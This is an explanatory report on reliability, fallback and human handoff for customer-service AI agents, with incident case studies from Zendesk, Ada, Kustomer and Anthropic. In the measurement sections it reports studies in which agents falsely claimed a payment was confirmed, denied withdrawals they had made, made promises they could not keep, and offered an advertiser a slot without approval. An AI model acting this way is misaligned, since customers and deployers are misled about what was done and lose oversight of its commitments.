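# Availability, Fallback and Human Handoff for AI Agents That Serve the Public

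## How services promise to stay up, and how AI agents fail

An AI agent is an AI system that converses with people and takes actions, such as issuing a refund, changing a booking or driving a car, with little or no human approval of each step. Businesses and public bodies now use such agents to serve the public. The organisation that does so is the deployer, and it often rents the underlying language model from another firm, the supplier. Anyone who deals with the agent in a transaction is a counterparty. This is usually a customer, but sometimes it is another firm's agent or a trader selling to the deployer. If the agent stops working, the counterparty depends on whatever backup the deployer has arranged, and the deployer may not have arranged any.

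Engineers who run large websites have worked on a narrower version of this problem for about twenty years. Their discipline, site reliability engineering (SRE), developed at Google, and much of its vocabulary comes from Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering*, which the company's engineers completely rewrote in 2026, partly to cover the impact of AI. Some of that vocabulary applies easily to agents, but some of it, above all the idea of a service being "up", fits them poorly.

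### What the customer meets

From the customer's side, an agent can fail in four ways. The most obvious is that it doesn't answer, because the chat window does not load or every message returns an error. The customer at least knows something is wrong and can look for a phone number.

A worse answer is harder to notice. The agent replies promptly and in good prose, but the reply is wrong, or less careful than it would have been a week earlier. Engineers call this silent degradation, because quality falls while the service still appears to be running. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documented a case of its own in 2025.

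An agent can also trap a customer in a loop. The customer asks for a person, the agent asks what the matter concerns, the customer explains, and the agent offers the same options as before. Either escalation or handoff may have failed, and the customer cannot tell which. Escalation is the decision to pass a case to someone with more authority or ability, and the agent may never make that decision. Handoff is the transfer itself, including the history of the case, and the agent may transfer the case correctly but into a queue that nobody staffs.

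The last kind of failure is a promise that nobody carries out. The agent tells the customer that a refund is on its way, or that a colleague will call tomorrow, but nothing in the company's systems makes either happen. A commitment is anything the agent has told a counterparty that the deployer will do. Broken commitments take longer to notice than outages because the customer leaves satisfied.

### Indicators, objectives and agreements

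A service level indicator (SLI) measures how well a service is working. Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends expressing it as the number of good events divided by the total number of events, which gives a scale from 0% (nothing works) to 100% (nothing is broken). A service level objective (SLO) is an internal target for that ratio over a period, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. A service level agreement (SLA) is a contractual promise to a customer, with a remedy if the provider breaks it.

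People often confuse service level objectives (SLOs) with service level agreements (SLAs). Google's *Service Level Objectives* suggests asking what happens when the operator misses the target. If there is no explicit consequence, the target is almost certainly an SLO. Google Search has no SLA with the public, but many of Google's business services have one with their users. A person chatting with a shop's AI agent generally has no SLA either. The shop may have one with its model supplier and receive a credit after an outage, but that contract gives nothing to a customer whose return wasn't processed.

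Sensible operators set the objective below 100%. Backup components can fail together, and the customer's own wifi fails more often than the service does. Software changes cause more outages than anything else, so a team that allowed no failures could never update its product. The failure that the objective allows, 100% minus the objective, is called the error budget. Over 30 days, or 43,200 minutes, an objective of 99.9% allows 43.2 minutes of failure, the figure in Google's *Availability Table*. An objective of 99% allows 7.2 hours. The budget can also be counted in requests. At 99.9%, a service that receives 3 million requests in four weeks may fail 3,000 of them, and a single outage that causes 1,500 errors uses half the budget.

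The budget gets its force from the rule for what happens when it runs out. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) says that at Google the team then freezes all changes, except urgent security fixes and repairs to whatever caused the trouble, until some of the budget is available again. A deployer of an AI agent can likewise stop editing the agent's instructions and tools, but it cannot stop the supplier from changing the underlying model unless the contract lets it keep a fixed version.

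The budget also doesn't reflect how failures affect people. Google acknowledges in a footnote that one four-hour outage a month probably annoys fewer users than four separate one-hour outages, and far fewer than a constant error rate of 0.5%, yet all three count the same against the budget. Three thousand failed requests could come from 3,000 people who each tried again and got through, or from 300 people who each tried ten times and never did.

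### Services in series, and standby services

An AI agent usually depends on other services, and the customer needs all of them to work at once. Suppose a customer's message passes through a helpdesk platform to a language model, which then consults the shop's order database, and each of the three works 99.9% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all three are working is 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999, or about 99.7%. Expected downtime over 30 days rises from 43.2 minutes for a single service to roughly 130 minutes for the chain, even though every firm has met its target.

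A critical dependency is a component whose failure brings down the whole service, such as the model supplier whose failure affected Zendesk's AI agents in June 2026. Treynor and colleagues' rule of thumb, the "rule of the extra 9", is that a service aiming for 99.99% availability needs critical dependencies that each reach 99.999%. If a dependency falls short, the operator has to build protection around it or publish a lower target, which Treynor and colleagues think is often the right choice.

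In a worked example by Treynor and colleagues, a service with a 99.99% objective may be down for 53 minutes a year. Five critical dependencies, each with 99.999% availability, use up 26 of those minutes, which leaves 27 for the service's own faults. The example assumes one complete outage a year and three that each affect a fifth of the service, equivalent to 1.6 complete outages, so the team has about 17 minutes to detect and repair each one. Raising the alarm takes two minutes and getting an engineer to a keyboard takes five, which leaves ten for the repair. By the time a human has come online to switch systems, the service has probably exceeded its allowed downtime, so Treynor and colleagues want it to switch to a standby automatically, which is called failover.

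Two copies of a service almost never fail independently, so multiplying the fractions of time each is down understates how often both are down together. If each copy is down 0.1% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down together only 0.0001% of the time, which is under three seconds a month. Google calls such calculations deceptive unless someone has listed and accounted for everything the two copies share. If a tenth of each copy's downtime comes from a shared cause, the pair is down for at least 4.3 minutes a month, about a hundred times the ideal figure. Geographic distance is a poor guide to independence, and two different systems in nearby places may protect a service better than the same system in two distant ones.

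The same reasoning applies to a deployer that signs up a second model supplier. If both suppliers rent machines in the same data centre, or if the deployer reaches both through the same helpdesk platform, one fault can make both unavailable. Unlike a copy of a database, the standby model also differs from the one it replaces, so instructions that engineers tuned for the first model may work less well on the second. After failover, the customer may then get a worse answer instead of an error message.

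### Failing softly

Graceful degradation means offering a reduced but safe service when full service is impossible. In Google's example, a mobile game that loses access to players' own pictures shows generic ones instead. Google advises measuring the share of responses served at full quality, so that reduced service is not counted as full service. Similarly, an airline's agent that loses its connection to the booking system could still give flight times and take customers' phone numbers, provided that someone calls them back.

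A fallback is what the customer gets when the agent cannot help: a simpler system, a human or a safe stop. The safe choice depends on the task. Treynor and colleagues contrast an exit door, which should unlock in a power cut, with a bank vault, which should stay locked when its badge reader loses contact with the database. Similarly, an agent that cannot check who it is talking to should presumably refuse to issue a refund but still answer questions about opening hours.

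A circuit breaker is software that stops a service from calling a dependency that keeps failing. If an agent's refund system stops responding, for example, the breaker might open after five failed calls in a row. The agent then tells customers immediately that refunds are unavailable, instead of keeping each one waiting thirty seconds. A minute later the breaker lets one trial call through, and normal service resumes if that call succeeds. The pause also protects the refund system from a flood of repeated requests. An ordinary breaker reacts only to errors and delays, so it will not open when a model returns fluent nonsense.

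After an incident, engineers write a postmortem. In a blameless postmortem, they look for causes in systems and procedures rather than assigning personal fault, because staff who expect punishment leave things out. If an employee deletes the line in an agent's instructions about offering a human, the engineers ask why one edit could reach every customer untested. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) opens a chapter on major outages in which no single component fails with a thorough postmortem from 2019, when people searching Google Maps for places in Japan mostly could not find them. Agents are prone to such outages. For example, the model and the ticketing tool may both work and the queue may accept the ticket, but nobody reads it because the team responsible for the queue has been disbanded.

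### Up and wrong

A web server attaches a status code to each reply, and codes in the 500s mean that the server failed. In *Dashboards & Dragons*, a talk about running language models at the financial data company Bloomberg, Griffith and Furino (2025) show a sample objective for such a service: more than 99.9% of requests should return something other than a code in the 500s. Under that objective, a reply that invents a refund policy counts as a good event if the server returns no error. Griffith and Furino list the correctness of a model's output as a separate issue. Reliability engineers have long made this separation. Google holds that correctness matters in every system but is usually not their responsibility, because it tends to be a property of the data. That division works tolerably for a photo store, but less well for an agent, because its answers are the service it provides.

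Even in ordinary software, a service's measurements can miss failures that matter to its users. *Product-Focused Reliability for SRE*, by Crous, Roth and Hurd, describes a database whose writes succeed 98% of the time, but the failing 2% include every attempt to save a draft email. In another of its examples, a user asks for a report, and the server records a success as soon as the request joins a queue, whether or not the report is ever produced. Lerner and Abrams, engineers at Google, found that many outages of their mobile products could not be observed from the server at all. The queued report's problem recurs when an AI agent says "I have passed this to our team" and the request is counted as handled, whether or not anyone on the team acts on it.

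An average success rate is also not enough to judge an agent's reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into consistency, robustness to disturbance, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning limits on how bad a failure can be. To measure consistency, they run each task several times, take its success rate *p*, and average (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Two agents that both succeed 70% of the time can therefore score very differently. An agent that handles seven kinds of request perfectly and always fails at three others scores 1, while one that succeeds 70% of the time on every kind scores 0.16. A deployer can route the first agent's three known problem types to staff,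 but can do little about the second agent because any request might fail. Across 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

Newer models still show the gap between solving a task once and solving it every time. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 simulated workdays, three times each, with other models playing the colleagues and customers. The best agent passed 68.2% of single runs. It solved 84.0% of the tasks at least once and 50.0% all three times, so on about a third of the tasks it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed in the same situation.

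### What to count for an agent

*Agentic Service-Oriented Computing*, a 2026 manifesto, proposes adding measures such as the rates of invented statements and broken constraints to the classical measures of uptime, speed and cost. Four indicators cover most of what matters to the person the agent serves, and each can be expressed as Google's ratio.

| Indicator | Good event | Out of |
|---|---|---|
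| Availability | The agent replies within a set time | All messages that customers send |
| Task success | The customer's matter ends correctly | All matters that customers bring |
| Time to reach a human | A person able to act joins within a set time | All requests for a person and all escalations |
| Commitments kept | The deployer does what the agent said, on time | All commitments the agent makes |

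Availability doesn't count wrong answers as failures, and it can even rise when an agent traps a user in a loop, because ten useless replies count as ten good events. If engineers measure it at the server, it also misses messages that never arrived.

Task success comes closer to what the customer wants but does not show how the agent got there. In *CXBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in banking, insurance, healthcare and other regulated fields. The agents reached the right outcome in 69.3% of runs, but in only 13.8% did they also follow the required process. In one example, two agents file the same payment dispute with a US bank, but only one tells the customer that the bank also requires written confirmation and where to send it. The bank's records are identical in both cases, but the other customer does not know that a letter is due.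 The 13.8% is a strict measure, because a run fails if it fails a single process check, however minor the fault, and Yu and colleagues do not present it as a finding of illegality. Still, the gap between the two figures is probably too large for strictness alone to explain.

At the scale of a call centre, another model will probably judge whether an agent succeeded. When Barres and colleagues had five models grade runs without a list of specific checks, four of them missed more than half of the failed runs.

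An average can hide long waits to reach a human. Google describes a service in which a typical request takes about 50 milliseconds but one in twenty takes twenty times as long, and a chart of the average hides the slow requests. A helpline should therefore set at least two targets, such as connecting 90% of customers within two minutes and 99% within ten. Customers who hang up must count as failures, because a firm that averages only answered calls will report shorter waits as more people give up. Even an accurate figure doesn't show whether the person who answers has the case history, and it omits customers who never found out how to ask for a human.

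A deployer must know what its agent has promised before it can count the commitments kept. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies promises that an agent cannot fulfil with its tools or the way it is run. Examples are "I'll remind you tomorrow" from software that runs only when the user writes, and "A colleague will call you back" from an agent that cannot create a task for a colleague. The researchers sent 293 requests that invited such promises to four small models that anyone can download. The models had no tools and no information about what the software could do later, and 45.9% of their replies contained an empty promise or a false report of something done. The figure was 4.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol, a leading commercial model, though that model also served as the judge. Telling the small models the facts about their situation cut failures nearly in half when the request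 was impossible. It made no difference when a scheduling tool was available, and the models still promised reminders without setting them.

A check of an agent's words against its actions must catch false denials as well as false claims of success. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) records an agent that clicked a "Pay" button and reported a message confirming payment, when no such message had appeared. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), which tested agents under banking conduct rules, found the opposite error. In 26.1% of the 287 conversations where the agent broke a rule, it denied an action it had taken, typically by carrying out a withdrawal and then telling the customer that the period for withdrawing had expired. Explicit claims of completion with no matching action occurred in only 0.1% of the 3,120 conversations tested.

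A perfect score for commitments kept can also mislead, because an agent can achieve it by refusing to promise anything, and a deployer can achieve it by honouring promises its agent had no authority to make. In one of the workdays that Barres and colleagues simulated, an agent at a television station offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it, and the advertiser immediately began to treat the slot as available. If the station aired the advertisement, it would keep the commitment, and the score would not reflect the agent's unapproved offer.

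Many customer-service departments instead track the deflection rate, the share of contacts that never reach staff. It measures saved labour, but managers easily mistake it for a measure of problems solved. Suppose that 1,000 customers make contact, the agent settles 600 cases and the other 400 customers go on to a person. The deflection rate is 60%. If the company then hides the option to speak to someone and 150 of those 400 give up, only 250 reach staff and the rate rises to 75%, although the agent has helped no more customers than before. If the handoff breaks completely, the rate reaches 100%. Logs do not easily separate customers who were helped from those who gave up. Google describes a similar difficulty with online shoppers, where it is very hard to tell a user who failed at a step from one who wandered off. The deployer therefore has to follow up the customers who left without reaching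 staff, for instance by counting those who return with the same problem within a week or by asking a sample of them whether they got an answer.

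## When the model supplier fails: Zendesk's AI agents, June 2026

Zendesk sells customer-service software to retailers and other businesses, including AI agents that answer their customers. The agents depend on OpenAI's language models. On 19 June 2026, problems with an OpenAI service in Europe disrupted Zendesk's agents. The disruption lasted less than an hour. Zendesk then published a postmortem, and the repairs it planned suggest that it had little backup.

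### Waiting for OpenAI

Zendesk (2026) gives two start times, 14:09 and 14:19 UTC, and one end time, 15:01, so the disruption lasted either 52 or 42 minutes. It affected businesses on all of Zendesk's pods, the groups of servers among which the company divides its accounts. Zendesk describes slow responses or intermittent errors for some customers rather than a complete outage of the agents. The fault also affected the AI tools that help a retailer's staff write and improve messages, so an employee who took over from a failing agent may have had to work without them. Zendesk doesn't say how many conversations failed or how many shoppers gave up.

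Zendesk attributes the trouble to "the Open AI service in the GCP EU region". GCP is Google's cloud platform, and the phrase could mean either that OpenAI was running its models there or that Zendesk was calling OpenAI from there. The disruption interrupted data flow through Zendesk's own systems and caused what the company calls cascading failures, in which one stalled component holds up others that rely on it. Zendesk does not explain why a European fault affected accounts on every pod.

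Zendesk's engineers monitored the situation until OpenAI's service recovered, and Zendesk's systems then resumed normal work without manual intervention. The only customer notice in the postmortem is from 9:30 a.m. Pacific time (16:30 UTC), an hour and a half after the disruption ended.

### Who could see it, and who owed what

A shopper sees only the retailer's chat window, so they cannot tell whether the fault lies with OpenAI, the retailer or their own internet connection. The shopper deals only with the retailer, which still owes any refund it owed before the chat failed but generally owes nothing for the failed chat.

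The retailer could see errors in its own Zendesk account if someone happened to be looking, but it could not easily learn the cause. OpenAI's public status page would probably have misled it. The page listed an incident on 19 June, but *chatgpt.com access issues* (2026), Pingoru's copy of the notice, shows that it kept people from opening ChatGPT's website in the early morning, about nine hours before Zendesk's trouble began. Alert24, another monitoring service, copied OpenAI's recent incidents about two days later. Its list, which may be incomplete, includes nothing that matches the problem Zendesk described. OpenAI warns in notices such as *Users may experience issue with Codex Cloud tasks* (2026) that its status page reports availability across all tiers, models and error types combined, and that individual customers' availability may differ.

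A retailer that took every OpenAI incident as a warning would instead have had too many warnings. Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026) shows that at least one incident was open during 358 of June's 720 hours. The count covers every OpenAI product, including many that no retailer's agent uses.

Zendesk was better placed, because the errors appeared in its own systems and it had contracts with both the retailer and OpenAI. It owed the retailer whatever their subscription agreement provided. Zendesk apologised for the inconvenience and did not mention credits. OpenAI could presumably see the fault most clearly, but it owed service only to Zendesk, under a contract that neither company has published.

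### A standby that nobody had checked

The last of the four repairs on Zendesk's list is to confirm whether the fallback to Azure OpenAI "is properly configured". Through Azure OpenAI, Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models from its own data centres. Zendesk therefore had, or thought it had, a second source for the models, but after the outage it still did not know whether that source would have worked. A configuration can look right for months while containing an expired password. The surest check is to send a small share of ordinary traffic through the standby every day, so that an error shows up while the main supplier is still running.

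Zendesk also plans to replace its single global fallback setting with a separate one for each service. It doesn't say what harm the global setting did, but services differ in how safely they can switch models. A tool that rewords an employee's draft can switch to almost any model, because the employee will discard a bad result, but an agent that cancels orders needs a standby model that someone has tested with its instructions and tools. With one setting for both, an engineer who doubts that the agent can switch safely has to leave the rewording tool broken too.

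The other two items made each other worse. Zendesk intends to "explore options for automatic failover with the API provider", which implies that its traffic did not move to a standby automatically on 19 June. Someone would have had to move it, but the on-call engineers never got a phone call. In the worked example by Treynor and colleagues, it takes seven minutes in total for an alarm to go off and an engineer to reach a keyboard. Without that call, even a perfectly configured standby at Zendesk might have sat unused for most of the disruption.

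Zendesk had run into trouble with its alerts before. In August 2025 its AI agents slowed down because an upgrade had pushed the system to its connection limit, and Zendesk (2025) resolved to get important alerts to the right team promptly. In March 2026 the default reply of one misconfigured agent pointed to an inactive dialogue, which set off a loop that disrupted services across the EU region for almost three and a half hours. Zendesk (2026) then promised to "fix and clarify on-call escalation paths", but the missed phone call came three months later. The faults were in different parts of the system, so the alerts may have failed for different reasons each time, but the commitments in the earlier postmortems evidently did not end the problems with alerts.

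In June 2026 Zendesk treated its dependence on OpenAI as something it could reduce, which it had not done a year earlier. When OpenAI suffered a global outage in June 2025, Zendesk (2025) recorded errors and delays over about 33 hours and posted its first notice more than seven hours after they began. Its engineers did not intervene, and under the heading for repairs the company wrote, "No remediation items listed as this was not caused by Zendesk." The later view is more useful because a retailer can choose its helpdesk company but has little say in which model supplier that company uses.

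How much the repairs would help depends on what fails next. Failover "with the API provider" probably means switching to another part of OpenAI's service. That would help with a regional fault, such as the 16-minute outage recorded in IsDown's *API down for EU Data Residency API customers* (2025), but not with a global one. Azure might cover a global OpenAI outage, although it also had problems in June 2026. The chatbot company boost.ai reported errors and delays on 8 June in *Performance degradation of Azure OpenAI models* (2026). Three days later another vendor, Kore.ai, warned its users of failures with one Azure-hosted model in several regions, according to Pingoru's *Azure OpenAI Service Degradation* (2026). Neither problem fell on 19 June, so a working Azure standby might well have kept Zendesk's AI agents running that afternoon. A failure in the underlying cloud infrastructure can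 also disrupt the agents. In June 2025, two days after the global OpenAI outage began, Google's cloud failed, and Zendesk (2025) listed its AI agents among the services affected.

Rules about where data may be kept limit the choice of standby further. If a European business requires its customers' messages to stay in the EU, Zendesk's standby must be there too, and it may have to run a different model. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*, for instance, lists EU data residency for GPT-6.1 Sol but not for the larger GPT-6 Astra.

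All four items are meant to keep a model answering. None helps the shopper when no model can answer, for example by showing a message that the agent is unavailable, offering a form for leaving a phone number, or transferring the shopper to staff. A retailer may be able to set these up itself, but it can only do so in time if it knows the agent is failing.

### Kustomer and Ada

Kustomer, a competitor of Zendesk, had a longer and more complete failure on 19 March 2026, when its AI features for customers and for staff both stopped responding. IsDown's *AIC/AIR May Not Respond* (2026) lists notices from 14:42 to 18:29, nearly four hours. In the third notice, an hour and a half in, Kustomer reported that it was working with its database provider. A second model supplier would not have helped, because the models were apparently not at fault. Pingoru's *Reported Third Party Event* (2026) does record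 a problem with the models the previous month, when an OpenAI incident threatened the same features for almost three hours and Kustomer referred its clients to OpenAI's status page. Kustomer kept its clients better informed than Zendesk did. It posted six notices before the March outage was over, so a retailer that read them could have put a warning on its website or called in more staff.

Ada, which also sells customer-service agents, often hands conversations to human staff when its models fail. It did so on 5 March 2026, when model capacity it rented from Azure failed in the middle of answers, as Pingoru's *Azure PTU failing midstream causing handoffs in the Unified Reasoner* (2026) shows. This is better for the shopper than an error message if the retailer has enough staff to handle the surge. Ada does not seem to consider it enough. After another supplier's errors increased handoffs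 in every region on 27 August, the company said it was changing its systems to retry failed requests and switch providers without the customer noticing, according to Pingoru's *Ada Outage History* (2026).

The handoff itself went wrong on 12 July, when a bug made some of Ada's agents pass conversations to a human before finishing the playbook, a set of steps for handling one kind of request. IsDown, in *Some AI Agent conversations transferring to a human agent* (2026), says the incident lasted about 32 hours. That figure overstates the disruption, because within a quarter of an hour of its first notice Ada reported that overall conversation handling was back to normal and that only certain playbook configurations might still be affected. The shoppers concerned still reached a person if one was available, but the retailer's staff had to do the work the agent had skipped, and anyone behind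 in the queue had to wait longer. A similar fault returned on 11 August for about an hour.

A handoff works only if the software at both ends works, because Ada's agents pass conversations into whichever helpdesk program the retailer's staff use. Pingoru and IsDown's *Issues with Ada's Zendesk integration are being investigated* (2026) records several other ways that transfer failed in 2026.

| Date | Fault | Duration |
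|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Transcripts of some chats did not reach Zendesk properly | About 4 hours |
| 26 May | Some users could not transfer to a person | 1 hour 17 minutes |
| 7 July | Handoffs to Oracle's software failed | 2 hours 33 minutes |
| 7 September | Some users talking to staff through Salesforce lost the connection | 47 minutes |

On 4 November Ada reported a complete outage that lasted 4 hours 42 minutes and affected its agents, email and social messaging. A platform that is completely down presumably cannot hand shoppers over to a person, so they need a way to reach staff that doesn't run through the agent's software, such as a phone number on the retailer's website.

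### What the suppliers promise

Model suppliers promise uptime only to a narrow group of customers. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* describes a service that costs more than standard processing and carries a 99.9% uptime agreement, which a footnote restricts to enterprise customers. Whether Zendesk had such an agreement in June is not public. Paying for this premium tier, then called Priority Processing, did not prevent delays during an incident on 2 June, which also affected customers on ordinary pay-as-you-go terms (OpenAI, 2026).

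On the same page, OpenAI also promises that GPT-5.6 Sol will produce more than 80 tokens (fragments of words) per second, 99% of the time. OpenAI calculates this from the median request in each five-minute period, so almost half the requests in a period could be slower without counting against it. If the remaining 1% works like an error budget, it allows 7.2 hours of slow service a month, enough for eight slowdowns as long as Zendesk's. According to OpenAI's FAQ, eligible enterprise agreements may provide credits for missed speed targets, and GPT-6 Astra has no speed agreement in Fast mode.

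According to the consultancy Redress Compliance, Microsoft's terms for Azure OpenAI give a credit of 10% of the month's charge if uptime falls below 99.9%, and 25% if it falls below 99%. Microsoft never pays in cash, and it owes nothing unless downtime exceeds 43.2 minutes in a 30-day month. If Zendesk's disruption had been a total failure of Azure, the reported length of 42 minutes would have earned no credit, and the other reported length, 52 minutes, would have earned 10%. A real claim would have been weaker, because uptime under the agreement depends only on whether the service answered, and many of Zendesk's requests were just slow. Redress Compliance also warns that a claim is likely to fail unless the customer opened a support case during the outage, which is hard to do if nobody has alerted the engineers.

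A 10% credit on a $100,000 monthly bill would save Zendesk $10,000, and the retailer would get a share only if its own contract with Zendesk said so. Lost sales are harder to recover. According to ConductAtlas's summary of OpenAI's business terms, neither OpenAI nor its customers can claim against the other for indirect or consequential losses, and the terms cap liability based on what the customer spent in the previous twelve months. A shopper who missed the deadline for returning a coat because the chat was failing would have to ask the retailer to extend it.

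## Worse answers with no outage: Anthropic's 2025 postmortem

When OpenAI's service faltered in June 2026, Zendesk at least received errors. In August and early September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models got worse answers and no error message. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), which Anthropic published on 17 September, traced the problem to three bugs, all in the systems that run the models.

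Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers reach the models through Anthropic's own programming interface (API), Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. Two retailers whose agents ask the same model the same question may therefore get answers from different chips running different code. Anthropic's standard is equally good answers everywhere, but for several weeks it did not meet that standard.

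### The three bugs

The longest-lasting bug sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic was preparing some servers for a version of its Sonnet 4 model that could read a million tokens at once. From 5 August, its routing software sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to those servers by mistake, and the answers were worse, though McAllister doesn't explain why. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which sent many more short requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

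Roughly 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The figure is so high because each person sends many messages. Even at a misrouting rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 45 messages has about a 30% chance that at least one is misrouted, if each is routed independently. But the routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-ups tended to go there too. On Amazon Bedrock the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests never exceeded 0.18%, and on Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%. A retailer's exposure depended heavily on where it bought access to the model. Anthropic began to deploy a fix on 4 September and finished deploying it on Bedrock on 18 September.

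Another bug put the wrong characters into answers. On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers, which occasionally caused its models to give a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Anthropic says a user who asked a question in English might have seen a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply. Code could also contain obvious mistakes. The bug affected Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change. Anthropic did not publish the share of requests affected. Software can easily detect Thai in an English reply, and Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

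The remaining bug was much harder to find. To write each token, a language model calculates a probability for every possible token, sets aside the unlikely ones and picks at random from the rest. To save time, Anthropic's TPUs used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. The method was supposed to be inexact only about the least probable tokens, where mistakes hardly matter. But a fault in the compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made the method return completely wrong results.

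Engineers had seen a symptom of this in December 2024, when the most probable token sometimes vanished from the list, and had patched it. They later found that one cause was the chips' mix of 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, which meant two steps could rank different tokens first. In late August 2025 they deployed code that fixed this mismatch. They thought this solved the problem, so they also removed the patch, which had been hiding the compiler fault as well.

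Anthropic confirmed that this bug affected its Haiku 3.5 model and reversed the change on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing that users' complaints matched the symptoms. Engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, as a precaution. The same question could get a good answer one time and a bad one the next, and the bug's behaviour changed when engineers turned on debugging tools. Anthropic now uses an exact method, which is slightly less efficient.

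### Why tests and complaints did not settle it

Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the reports contradicted one another. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect the increase with that day's change to traffic routing, because the change looked ordinary.

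Before a release, Anthropic's engineers run benchmarks, make spot checks and try the change on a small "canary" group of users. These tests also missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still finishes the task. Anthropic also admits that it relied too much on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary by chance.

For example, suppose the model normally passes 80% of test questions, but only 60% of those sent to the wrong server. If 0.8% of questions are misrouted, the overall score falls by 0.16 percentage points. If 16% are misrouted, it falls by 3.2 points. In a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points, so engineers would probably notice a fault as large as the one in the worst hour, but could not detect the smaller one in the preceding three weeks. They would need about 250,000 questions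 for a 0.16-point fall to be twice the typical chance variation.

Engineers also couldn't simply read the bad answers, because Anthropic's privacy rules limit their access to users' conversations, especially those that nobody has reported. Willison (2025) points out in *Anthropic* that this made the investigation particularly difficult. The rules protect users, and a customer-service deployer would presumably want the same protection for its own customers' messages.

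InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports a different criticism from the software engineer Mike Hearn, that Anthropic seemed to have no unit tests, which check one small piece of code against a known correct result. Such a test might have caught the faulty token selection, since the same code gave correct results on an ordinary processor. But the fault appeared only with certain combinations of settings and workload, so a simple test could easily have missed it. A unit test would not have caught the routing bug, because each server was doing what engineers had set it up to do.

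The routing bug was large by the standards of site reliability engineering. A failure rate of 0.8% is eight times what a 99.9% objective allows. If traffic was even through the month, the worst hour would have used about 22% of a 30-day error budget. But an indicator that counts server errors would have recorded every misrouted request as a good event.

Anthropic promised tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and continuous quality tests on the systems that serve real users. Testing those systems matters more for a routing fault, which a test on a separate machine cannot detect. The company also promised better tools for investigating complaints without giving up users' privacy, and asked users to keep reporting bad answers.

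### Settings, memory and instructions

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published seven months later in April 2026, attributes another decline to three changes to the software around the model. The changes affected Claude Code, the office assistant Cowork and the Agent SDK, a toolkit other firms use to build agents. They did not affect customers who used the models directly through the API.

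| Change | In effect | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Answers came faster, but users found them less intelligent |
| Software deleted old reasoning after an hour's pause | 26 March to 10 April | It deleted reasoning at every later turn instead of once, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
| Anthropic told the model to keep its text short | 16 to 20 April | One evaluation fell by 3% |

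A deployer could easily make any of these mistakes. A retailer that tells its agent to be brief, or shortens the history the agent receives to save money, may get worse answers from an unchanged model. Testing beforehand may not reveal the problem. Anthropic tested the brevity instruction for several weeks without finding harm, and saw the 3% drop only when it used a broader set of evaluations. A shop that tries a new instruction on twenty sample questions is unlikely to detect a drop that small.

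Anthropic's employees did not catch the problems through their own use of the product because many of them were using a version for testing new features. Two unrelated changes also made the memory bug hard to reproduce internally. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the public version. InfoQ (2026) presents this as a lesson for any team that changes the software around a model.

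Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort deliberately. Its own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, and it explained the change in a dialog box. The company had said in 2025 that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. The 2026 change did not strictly contradict that, since the stated aim was to stop the program from appearing frozen. But it makes little difference to the person who gets the answer whether quality fell because of a bug or a decision to shorten waits.

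The users who complained this time were well placed to notice worse answers, whereas someone who contacts a shop's agent twice a year has nothing to compare its answers with. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quotes a senior director at the chipmaker AMD who no longer trusted Claude with complex engineering, and describes users trading benchmarks to work out what had changed. Nolan's *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (2026) also reports anger among some of the company's most prolific users. Even so, about seven weeks passed between the first change and the full explanation on 23 April.

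Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been open and told Fortune (2026) that its postmortem documented the causes in full. It also reset usage limits for all subscribers, who did not have to prove that they had received bad answers. The reset did not cover customers of the firms that had built agents with the toolkit.

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its programming agent, in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found gradual shifts in behaviour and several smaller faults, but no single large cause. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the user johnzfitch, describes another fault that the team missed. OpenAI had shipped the fault on 1 October, a month before the team published its findings, and johnzfitch reported it with a diagnosis on 8 January 2026.

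Status pages are a poor source on such faults because suppliers use the word "degraded" loosely. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), from November, turned out to be about elevated errors. The first entry in OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), from October, does not specify whether answers were late, missing or wrong.

### Can an agent tell that it is failing?

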